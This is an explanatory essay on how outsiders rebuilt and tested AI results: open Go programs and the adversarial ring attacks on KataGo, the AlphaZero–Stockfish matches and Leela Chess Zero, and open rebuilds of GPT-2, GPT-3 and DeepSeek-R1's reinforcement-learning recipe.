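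These changes make KataGo a less strict check of AlphaZero's exact method, but it supports the broader claim that a program can start from random play, use no human games and become superhuman. The Go-specific inputs don't account for much of its success. In two-day test runs without these inputs or two small Go-specific shortcuts, the program took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

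Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo were separate programs but not fully independent. Wu notes that Leela Zero also trained on games played by ELF OpenGo's networks, which probably sped up its learning. Those games are unlikely to have contributed to Leela Zero's early wins over professionals, because it was already beating professionals by April 2018, the month Facebook trained its first strong ELF OpenGo network.

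### Twenty wins in twenty games

That first network, which Tian and colleagues call the prototype, beat four leading professionals 20–0. Each professional played five games, with no time limit and extra pay for winning. The program had 50 seconds per move on one GPU, enough for about 80,000 visits, or 1,600 a second. Its search was much slower than that of AlphaZero, which evaluated about 16,000 positions a second in Go, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

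If the two sides had been equally strong, the chance of a 20–0 result would have been about one in a million. A program that wins 86% of its games would still win 20 in a row about 5% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the prototype's true win rate was above 86%, a lead of roughly 315 Elo points. It puts no upper limit on the lead, because the Elo formula needs at least one loss. The result is weaker evidence about each professional than about the group, because a program that wins 55% of its games against one player has a 5% chance of beating that player five times in a row.

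This calculation treats the games as independent samples of play by strong professionals. It can't account for a strategy that none of the four tried, or one they might have found after a hundred games.

The prototype is also the model that Facebook cannot reproduce, so the team has only indirect evidence that the final network from its later, reproducible run is superhuman. That network is about 150 Elo stronger than the prototype, so Tian and colleagues infer that it is also stronger than the best humans. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that a network that beats the prototype would also do better against people.

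### What the open copies revealed

With a working program, outsiders could run experiments that DeepMind had not published. In one ablation, Tian and colleagues trained two small networks for 12 hours each on the same hardware, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and one with AlphaZero's. The AlphaZero network won 100 games to 0. The team attributes this to the time AlphaZero's procedure saves by not waiting for the gatekeeper's test games. On Facebook's hardware, switching to AlphaZero's procedure made self-play more than five times as fast.

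They also found that the program depends on search, since doubling the number of visits made even the final network about 200 Elo points stronger. At one point the team accidentally gave the move probabilities only 1/362 of their proper weight in the loss. The program still reached about the level of a strong amateur but then barely improved, which suggests that it needs to learn which moves to consider as well as how to predict the winner.

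The rebuild also cast doubt on one of DeepMind's statements. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly throughout training" without the oscillations that earlier research had led people to expect. ELF OpenGo's strength against fixed opponents rose overall but fluctuated, even after the team made the training steps smaller. The network at the end of the run beat the prototype in 60% of games, a lead of about 70 Elo points, whereas the somewhat earlier snapshot that the team selected as its final network was about 150 points ahead of the prototype.

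The two findings may not conflict. Facebook followed AlphaZero in dropping the gatekeeper, which would have kept a temporarily weaker network from generating games. The results also depend on how strength is measured. Facebook's team saw a decline partway through training when it compared all the networks with one another, but not when it rated each network mainly against its neighbours.

Ladders were another weakness. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group while the other keeps extending it by a stone, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A single stone far away can decide whether the capture succeeds. Human beginners learn this early, but DeepMind's researchers had noticed that AlphaGo Zero learned it late. Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and tested their network on them throughout training. It improved, got worse each time the team lowered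 the learning rate, and then recovered, but it never stopped making mistakes. Raising the number of visits from 1,600 to 6,400 helped but did not solve the problem. In several games against the professionals, the program's estimate of its chances of winning dropped suddenly. The team took these drops as a sign of such weaknesses, but the professionals could not keep their advantage.

### Programs trained to beat KataGo

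Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a much larger weakness in KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones, which they could do because KataGo's developer had released networks from throughout its training.

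Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the computer scoring rules favored the adversary. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a weakness unrelated to passing. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often collapsing only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, which they estimate is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour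 on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they put all players in a single order. KataGo's high rating predicts its results against people who play normally, but not against an opponent that has trained on its mistakes. DeepMind and Facebook used "superhuman" to mean beating the best humans and programs available, so a superhuman program could still lose to a strategy that a human could carry out.

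Wang and colleagues report that the attack "transfers" to other Go programs, but the adversary itself won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though even that is surprising for such a weak player. A Go expert on the team did far better with the same strategy. After studying the adversary's games, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a professional would expect to beat anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt.

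Outsiders have replicated the attack too. KataGo's developer, who had no obvious reason to want the attack to work, confirmed both the passing trick and the cyclic weakness. The researchers put their adversary on a public server for a month, where novices could confirm that it was easy to beat.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar result from Timbers and others, who attacked a proprietary copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits per move. Because that copy is proprietary, outsiders cannot study its mistakes as they have studied KataGo's. KataGo's users had been playing against it and analysing games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness before.

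### Attempts to close the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed 0.08% of its training games to start from positions that arise in the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After the researchers trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. A new cyclic adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. Another adversary exploited an unrelated blunder, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because the rule against repeating a position forbids it. That adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

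For its second defence, the team spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, which had used less than 5% as much compute as the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits. The new adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder. An adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

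For the third defence, the team trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional networks used in earlier Go programs. Convolutional networks build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and vision transformers do not. The team made the change because KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it still lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits.

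This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never see the positions that would expose those habits. If they are right, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero probably have the same weakness, because they also learned through self-play. Outsiders can't test this directly without DeepMind's weights.

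## Chess: Leela Chess Zero and the AlphaZero match results

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself, also learned chess, and in 2017 it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but Stockfish is free and its code is public. Outsiders could therefore judge how well DeepMind had set up Stockfish, and several immediately objected.

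### The match of December 2017

AlphaZero's opponent in the match was Stockfish 8, a chess-playing program, or engine, that had won the 2016 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a public tournament for engines. Stockfish judged positions with a formula that people had designed and tuned, using features such as pawn structure and king safety, and it examined about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero used a neural network to judge positions and examined about 80,000 a second. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. It had White, who moves first, in 25 of its wins.

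In *AlphaZero Chess*, a collection of early reactions, Doggers printed a comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. Romstad thought the score meant little because of the match conditions. Each engine had a fixed one minute per move, which wasted the work Stockfish's programmers had put into making it spend extra time at critical moments. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish and run it with 64 search threads, far more than anyone had tested properly.

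His other complaint was about memory. Stockfish stores positions it has already analysed in a hash table, so that it doesn't have to analyse them again when it reaches them by another route. DeepMind gave the table 1 gigabyte, which Romstad considered much too small for so many threads. He expected a much higher percentage of draws under more normal conditions. He added that AlphaZero could have played better too if DeepMind had put more work into it.

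The two programs also ran on different hardware, and Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans." The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave the result little credit because he believed AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer and Stockfish on something like his laptop. This confuses training with playing, since DeepMind trained AlphaZero on thousands of TPUs but used only four in the match. Still, nobody could say how many ordinary processors would be equivalent to four TPUs, because Stockfish cannot use a TPU.

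Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, objected that Stockfish had played without an opening book, a stored library of good first moves. DeepMind's paper includes some evidence on this point from a further 100 games played from each of 12 popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these games, drew 886 and lost 24. It was still clearly ahead, but by less than in the main match, where it lost no games.

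### DeepMind's rerun

A year later, in *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a new 1,000-game match against the same champion version of Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

| | December 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |
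| Elo lead implied by the score | 100 | 52 |
| Time allowed | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |

The Elo figures count a draw as half a win and half a loss. AlphaZero's lead was 400 × log₁₀(64 ÷ 36), or about 100 points, in the first match and 400 × log₁₀(57.45 ÷ 42.55), or about 52, in the second.

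Luck is unlikely to explain why AlphaZero won 28% of its games in 2017 but only 15.5% in the rerun. If its true chance of winning a game had been 15.5% in both, it would have won 28 or more of the 100 games in 2017 only about one time in a thousand. Its unbeaten record is less remarkable, because at the rerun's loss rate of 0.6%, it would get through 100 games without a loss more than half the time. These figures treat the games as independent, which is generous, since two engines starting from the same position may play similar games. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%.

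DeepMind changed several conditions at once, so we can't tell from the two results how much each change mattered. Stockfish also received endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, explained that in games against Stockfish where the team wanted more variety, AlphaZero picked its opening moves at random from those it rated almost as highly as the best. This may have lowered its score by a few points.

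The additional matches addressed other complaints. AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish, a version with a strong opening book, and Stockfish in games that began from the 2016 TCEC championship openings. DeepMind also gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish, which needed about ten times as much to draw level. Silver and colleagues compared one of AlphaZero's TPUs to a Titan V, a graphics card anyone could buy.

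Readers could easily miss how much the claim had shrunk. The ChessBase writer Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, described the rerun as having "roughly the same result" and put AlphaZero's lead at 104 Elo points, twice what the score implies. (He is not the David Silver who led DeepMind's team.)

The rerun was more careful than the first match, but DeepMind again supplied both programs and ran every game. It published 210 of the games, including one that AlphaZero lost to Stockfish in 22 moves. Outsiders could use these games to study how AlphaZero played, but they still had to trust DeepMind for the overall score.

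### How volunteers built Leela Chess Zero

Romstad had suggested in 2017 that volunteers might be able to train a program like AlphaZero by pooling their computers. On January 9, 2018, another Stockfish developer, Gary Linscott, announced such a project, Leela Chess Zero. Linscott had no obvious stake in proving DeepMind right, since he worked on the engine that had lost to AlphaZero. Pascutto helped write the program, which adapted the code of Leela Zero, his rebuild of AlphaGo Zero. Like AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero started from the rules and random play.

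Leela entered TCEC's lowest division in April 2018 and finished last. It lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one only because its opponent crashed. The rebuild would have looked like a failure at that point, but the volunteers kept training it, and in August it won the same division with 14 wins, 12 draws and two losses. That autumn it beat Komodo in a 30-game match for third place in Chess.com's engine championship.

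In February 2019 Leela reached the TCEC final, a 100-game match against Stockfish, and lost by 50.5 points to 49.5. In May it won the next final by 53.5 to 46.5, with 14 wins, seven losses and 79 draws. It was the first engine with a deep neural network to win the title.

Neither final shows clearly which engine was stronger. A one-point margin over 100 games is close to a tie. Even in the May final, Leela would have had about a 9% chance of winning 14 or more of the 21 decisive games if each had been equally likely to go either way. The two matches do show that within 16 months of starting, volunteers had used DeepMind's method to build an engine about as good as the best in the world.

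### What the missing details cost

Over major training runs named Test10, Test20, and Test30, Leela's developers kept changing settings that DeepMind had not published. One was c_puct, the search's exploration constant, which Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* calls one of the crucial details missing from DeepMind's original paper. The developers decided that their Test10 value had been too low and raised it to 5.0 in Test20, but that "never really worked," and they suspended the run in November 2018. In Test30 they kept the value at 5.0 but added a technique called policy sharpening to offset the harm. When DeepMind published its full paper on December 6, they learned that the right value was about 2.4.

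Leela's developers had also guessed wrong about randomness. The AlphaGo Zero paper limited the random choice of moves in training games to the first 30 moves, but the 2017 chess paper mentioned no limit. They followed the chess paper and kept the randomness for the whole game.

This made Leela overestimate its chances in some endgames. Pascutto explained why in TalkChess' *Alphazero news* (2018), a discussion thread among engine programmers. Many endgames are draws if both sides play correctly, even when one side has an advantage. In Leela's training games, however, the defender would sooner or later make a random blunder and lose. The network learned from these games that the side with the advantage usually won, so it wrongly predicted wins in the same endgames against opponents who didn't blunder.

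The 2018 paper's main text still described the random choice without a limit, while the accompanying pseudocode, an outline of the program in simplified code, stopped it after 30 moves, counting both players' moves. The Leela developer Alexander Lyashuk asked about the conflict in the TalkChess thread, and Lai confirmed that the pseudocode was right. Lai, who was speaking for himself and not for DeepMind, also said in the thread that the team had published its algorithms in enough detail for others to replicate them easily. This was not true of the 2017 paper, but it was largely true of the 2018 paper, though Lai had to clear up some of the details.

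The developers spent most of the next two weeks experimenting and concluded that AlphaZero's settings were good and that policy sharpening was bad. By then their tournament engine still used a network about six months old, and volunteers had begun to leave. On December 19 they stopped experimenting and lowered the learning rate, which improved the network immediately. They later sent a network from Test30 to TCEC's top division.

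No one can say how many Elo points Leela lost because of the missing details. Its developers warned that changing settings mid-run makes the results hard to interpret, and they were improving other parts of the program in the same month. Leela had already beaten Komodo before DeepMind disclosed any of these details. The gaps in the 2017 paper slowed Leela's development and weakened its endgames, but did not prevent it from becoming a top engine.

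### Did untried moves start as lost or as drawn?

The starting value of untried moves has also caused confusion for years. A move has no average value until the search has tried it, so the program has to assume one. DeepMind's pseudocode sets it to 0. In DeepMind's papers, a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Together, these imply that an untried move is initially valued as a draw.

Lyashuk asked about this as well. Lai replied that AlphaZero uses the scale from −1 to 1 only when training the network. During play, it converts every value to a scale from 0 to 1 before the search uses it. On that scale a draw is 0.5 and a loss is 0, so an untried move, which starts at 0, is initially treated as a loss.

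The starting value of an untried move can change which move the search tries next. Suppose the search has made 100 visits, c_puct is 1.25, and values run from 0 to 1. The favourite move has 80 visits, an average value of 0.6 and a network probability of 0.5, which gives it a search score of about 0.68. An untried move has a network probability of 0.02, so its exploration bonus is 0.25. If it starts as lost (0), its score is 0.25 and the search skips it. If it starts as drawn (0.5), its score is 0.75 and the search tries it next. Treating untried moves as drawn would therefore make the search spend visits on many moves that the network rates as bad.

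The scale also changes the effect of c_puct. A win and a loss differ by 1 on DeepMind's scale and by 2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the exploration bonus must double on the wider scale to have the same influence. DeepMind's published starting value of 1.25 therefore corresponds to 2.5 on the wider scale, close to the 2.4 that Leela's developers reported. A team that used 1.25 on the wider scale would have given the exploration bonus half the weight it had in AlphaZero.

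Nor was c_puct really a constant. The 2018 paper revealed that it grows with the number of visits, N:

c_puct = 1.25 + ln((1 + N + 19,652) ÷ 19,652)

AlphaZero's exploration rate is about 1.29 in its training games, which used 800 visits per move, and about 5.2 in a search of a million visits, so a long search considers a wider range of moves. *Understanding CPuct settings in Lc0 v0.19.1* (Jupiter, 2018) reports that 19,652, a constant in AlphaZero's formula for this rate, was among Leela's default settings by December 20.

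Pascutto found the episode "a bit funny." He had first assumed a scale from 0 to 1 because older programs of this type used that scale. Others pointed out that DeepMind's papers used −1 to 1, and the team changed its code to match, which moved the code further from what AlphaZero did.

The Leela project's own accounts still differ on how AlphaZero values untried moves. According to the developers' report on December 2018, AlphaZero treats them as losing, but Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, part of the project's documentation, gives their starting value as 0, meaning a draw. Lai's version is more credible because he worked on the program and answered the question directly. The error does not affect Leela's play, because Leela estimates the value of an untried move from the position before it.

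### The method and the match

Leela is strong evidence for DeepMind's claim that a program can start from random play, learn only from its own games and become a top chess engine. Its developers built it without DeepMind's code or weights. They tested it in a tournament that neither they nor DeepMind ran, against a newer Stockfish than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

Leela makes AlphaZero's 28–0 score from 2017 more plausible, but no rebuild can confirm it, because the score is a claim about one particular system. In 2018 Kai Laskos, a member of the TalkChess forum, found that Leela on his computer beat Stockfish 8 heavily, much as AlphaZero had, but lost narrowly to the newer Stockfish 10. However, Leela needed a hardware advantage about 2.5 times as large as AlphaZero's to get similar results. These were one person's informal tests, but they suggest that Leela was still weaker than AlphaZero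 a year after DeepMind's announcement.

Outsiders could check the criticisms of the match more thoroughly than they could check the match itself. Stockfish 8 is still available, so anyone can measure how much strength it loses with one minute per move or a 1 GB hash table, even without access to AlphaZero.

### Leela and Stockfish today

Leela won the TCEC title again in 2020, but Stockfish has won every season since. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced much of its hand-designed formula for judging positions with a small neural network that runs quickly on ordinary processors. Because Stockfish has used learned judgment since then, its later victories do not count against DeepMind's claim.

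Leela lost the six finals from Season 23 to Season 28, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. Stockfish won the last of these, in 2025, by 57.5 to 42.5 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). That score corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points, the same as AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 in DeepMind's rerun, although the openings and hardware were different.

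Leela did not reach the final in 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* lists the top division scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for the newcomer Reckless and 31 for Leela. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59 to 41. A poster in TalkChess' *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) noted that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the division, but another replied that the division has too few games for this to mean much.

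Today's Leela is no longer a copy of AlphaZero. In AlphaZero's convolutional network, information takes at least seven steps to travel from one corner of the board to the opposite corner. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress*, the developers switched to transformers, which can connect distant squares directly, and added a component that learns which squares matter to each other in a given position. When choosing moves without search, their best transformer in early 2024 was 270 Elo points stronger than their best convolutional network. Most of Leela's recent networks also learn from stored games of earlier versions instead of playing new ones as they train. Leela's evidence that AlphaZero's method works therefore comes mainly from its 2018 and 2019 networks.

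### Grandmaster chess without search

In February 2024 DeepMind made a new claim about chess, and this time an open rebuild already existed to compare it with. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the paper that made the claim, describes a transformer that plays without looking ahead. The researchers took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They then distilled Stockfish into the transformer by training it to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in total. To play, the transformer rates each legal move and chooses the one with the highest rating.

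The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 against humans in blitz games, which last only a few minutes. The researchers call this result against humans grandmaster level, but the model's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299.

Leela's developers responded within weeks with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). They tested their own networks on 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles using DeepMind's method, in which the network judges the position after each legal move and the program plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. To solve a puzzle, the program has to find every move of the solution, except that any checkmate counts. The developers took the scores for DeepMind's model from a chart in DeepMind's paper rather than running the model themselves. They reported that their latest networks were significantly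 stronger. Their best network solved more puzzles by playing its top suggested move, without comparing the resulting positions, than DeepMind's did with its full method.

The same test came closest to directly comparing AlphaZero with its rebuild. In DeepMind's chart, AlphaZero's network scored about the same as the identically designed network from Test30, Leela's 2018 run. This comparison covers only how well the networks assess positions, because neither program was searching.

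Leela's developers had an interest in the outcome, and they ran the test with their own software, which they had not yet released. But DeepMind's researchers made the comparison themselves in the revised paper of October 2024, with similar results:

| Program | Search | Rating in DeepMind's tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter model | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
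| Leela, judging the position after each move | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, playing its first suggestion | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, judging the position after each move | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Leela | 400 visits | 2858 | 99.6% |

Leela's 119-point lead in the tournament corresponds to an expected score of about 66% against DeepMind's model. The two were nearly equal on the 10,000 puzzles, and Leela was only 19 points ahead against other programs on Lichess. The table probably understates Leela's lead, because DeepMind's team used an older Leela network, T82, instead of the transformer that Leela's developers considered their best.

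Ruoss and colleagues warn that such comparisons come "with a lot of caveats." Leela takes the earlier moves of the game as input, which helps it avoid draws by repetition, while DeepMind's model gets little more than the current position. The programs also learned in different ways. Leela's network could already play this well without search, and these differences matter much less to that point than to the question of which training method is better.

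DeepMind's claim was therefore true, but the strength it described was not new. Without Leela, readers could have compared the model only with AlphaZero's network, which was about 300 points weaker, so the advance would have looked much larger. An open rebuild can show whether a result is new as well as whether it is true, because outsiders can run it on tests created after it was built. The new parts of DeepMind's paper were the evidence that a network could learn to play this well just by imitating Stockfish's estimates, and a public dataset for studying how.

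DeepMind released both its model's weights and its training code. Leela's volunteers had published T82's weights, but Ruoss and colleagues could find no account of the network's exact design, training data or training procedure, so outsiders could run it but not rebuild it.

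## Language models: rebuilding GPT-2, GPT-3 and reasoning models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to score than rebuilt Go and chess programs, which people could test by whether they won games. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Its benchmark score can change with the wording of the questions and the number of worked examples in the prompt, so two teams can test the same model and get different numbers.

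### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published a paper and a small version of the model, then released larger versions in stages over the following months.

In August, before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of that size. Neither had worked on language models before. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argue that withholding a model protects the public only if it is hard to rebuild.

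OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training code or dataset. The students adapted the code for Grover, another group's text generator, and left its hyperparameters mostly unchanged. They knew that OpenAI had built its dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but OpenAI's paper gave few details about how it cleaned them. The students removed Wikipedia, near-duplicates and any page shorter than 128 tokens. A sample of the original dataset, which OpenAI released later, included documents as short as 40 tokens. The students wrote to OpenAI's researchers several times to clarify details of the model and the tests, without success.

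Gokaslan and colleagues compared the two models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" despite the differences in training data. This is good evidence that OpenAI's method works when others use it, since training a language model amounts to lowering its perplexity. It is weaker evidence that the two models wrote equally convincing fake articles, the ability that had worried OpenAI. After OpenAI released its largest model that November, anyone could compare the two directly.

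Another student, Connor Leahy, had announced a rebuild a few months earlier. In *Addendum*, he admits that his model was not identical to OpenAI's because he "simply didn't have all the details." He had also let training text leak into the test, which makes a model look better than it is. In his technical account, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he complains at length about the confusing documentation of Google's chips and software. A rebuild needs to be tested as carefully as the original, and someone working alone with unfamiliar tools may not be able to do that.

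### GPT-3 and Meta's OPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI mainly claimed that a model this large could do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). The company sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights, so outsiders could test it but not study how it worked.

Two years after GPT-3, researchers at Meta set out to replicate it. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models. The largest, OPT-175B, is the same size as GPT-3 and mostly follows its published hyperparameters. Meta assembled its own training text from books, news, Reddit conversations and parts of a public collection called the Pile.

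Meta also published the team's logbook, a day-by-day record of the training. The run used 992 GPUs over about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart it by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. The training also became unstable several times, with the model's errors suddenly growing. The engineers then went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and continued. They also tried a different training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled.

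Papers usually omit such interventions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because testing what each one contributed would be too expensive, as developers would have to repeat much of the run. An outsider who followed a paper's planned settings exactly could therefore see training fail and wrongly blame the method.

In zero-shot tests, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and did worse on three. On three others, both families of models gave erratic results, probably because the tests had few questions. For one-shot and few-shot prompts, the text of the OPT paper describes the two models' average performance as similar, but the caption to its chart describes OPT as lagging behind.

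Some of the gap may come from the tests rather than the models. OPT did consistently worse than GPT-3 on MultiRC, a reading test. But when Meta's team tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, they could not reproduce OpenAI's published score, and they concluded that OpenAI had probably run the test differently. The paid version may also have differed from the original GPT-3. When OPT beat it at detecting hate speech, Meta's researchers suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls.

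Jingfeng Yang, an applied scientist at Amazon, judged the result more harshly. In *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?*, Yang counts a rebuild as a failure if it is at least as large as GPT-3 but does not match the scores in OpenAI's paper. By that standard, both OPT-175B and BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion weights, failed "to some extent." In the slides *GPT-3/ChatGPT*, Yang suspects the training data is to blame, because OpenAI used a classifier to filter out low-quality text and the OPT and BLOOM teams did not.

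Yang and Meta's team mostly disagree about what counts as success. Gundersen's definition requires the same conclusion, not the same numbers. OPT succeeded by that standard because it showed that a second team could train a model of this size to do many tasks from a short prompt. It did not show that OpenAI's paper contained everything needed to reach GPT-3's scores, and Yang's complaint suggests that the paper left out something necessary.

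These rebuilds were cheaper than the original but still too expensive for most universities. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that training BLOOM took 433 megawatt-hours of electricity and training OPT took 324, compared with 1,287 for GPT-3. Meta's researchers say that failed runs and preliminary experiments roughly doubled OPT's carbon footprint.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. The company attributed o1's skill at mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI published charts of o1's rising scores, but it hid the full reasoning from users and did not disclose the algorithm, training data or model size, so nobody could rebuild o1 from what it published.

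On January 20, 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of a comparable model, R1. It also described its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Nature published an expanded version of the paper that September.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek's R1 | OpenAI's o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
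| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| Aider (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The two columns come from different testers: the o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek's researchers had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China. The AIME, a contest for American high-school students, had 30 problems in 2024, so R1's 0.6-point lead on it amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. R1 is close to o1 in mathematics and contest programming and clearly behind it in factual recall.

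Outsiders could download R1 and test it themselves instead of relying on DeepSeek's testing. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. Within a week, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking adjusted for writing style.

### The training recipe

DeepSeek first trained a simpler model, R1-Zero, to find out how far reinforcement learning could go alone. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text, and gave it questions whose answers a program can check. Training repeats four steps:

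1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. A further reward encourages the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage, A.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

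The advantage is:

A = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If four of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model learns most from a right answer to a question it usually gets wrong. DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares the answers with one another.

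The weights change to increase this quantity, averaged over all the answers:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

Here ρ is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, divided by the probability that the model gave it when the answer was generated. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the benefit of changing the probability further and so keeps the model from changing too much after a few lucky answers. The last term penalizes drift from an earlier copy of the model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The January paper printed the formula without giving values for ε or β.

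R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, or to 77.9% according to the expanded paper. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked its own work. According to the expanded paper, it almost never used the word "wait" early in training but used it often after about 8,000 steps. The researchers gave it no examples of such behavior in this stage, although its original training text may have contained many.

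R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 with a longer procedure. The team fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and retrained the base model on all 800,000. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that other models rated helpful and harmless.

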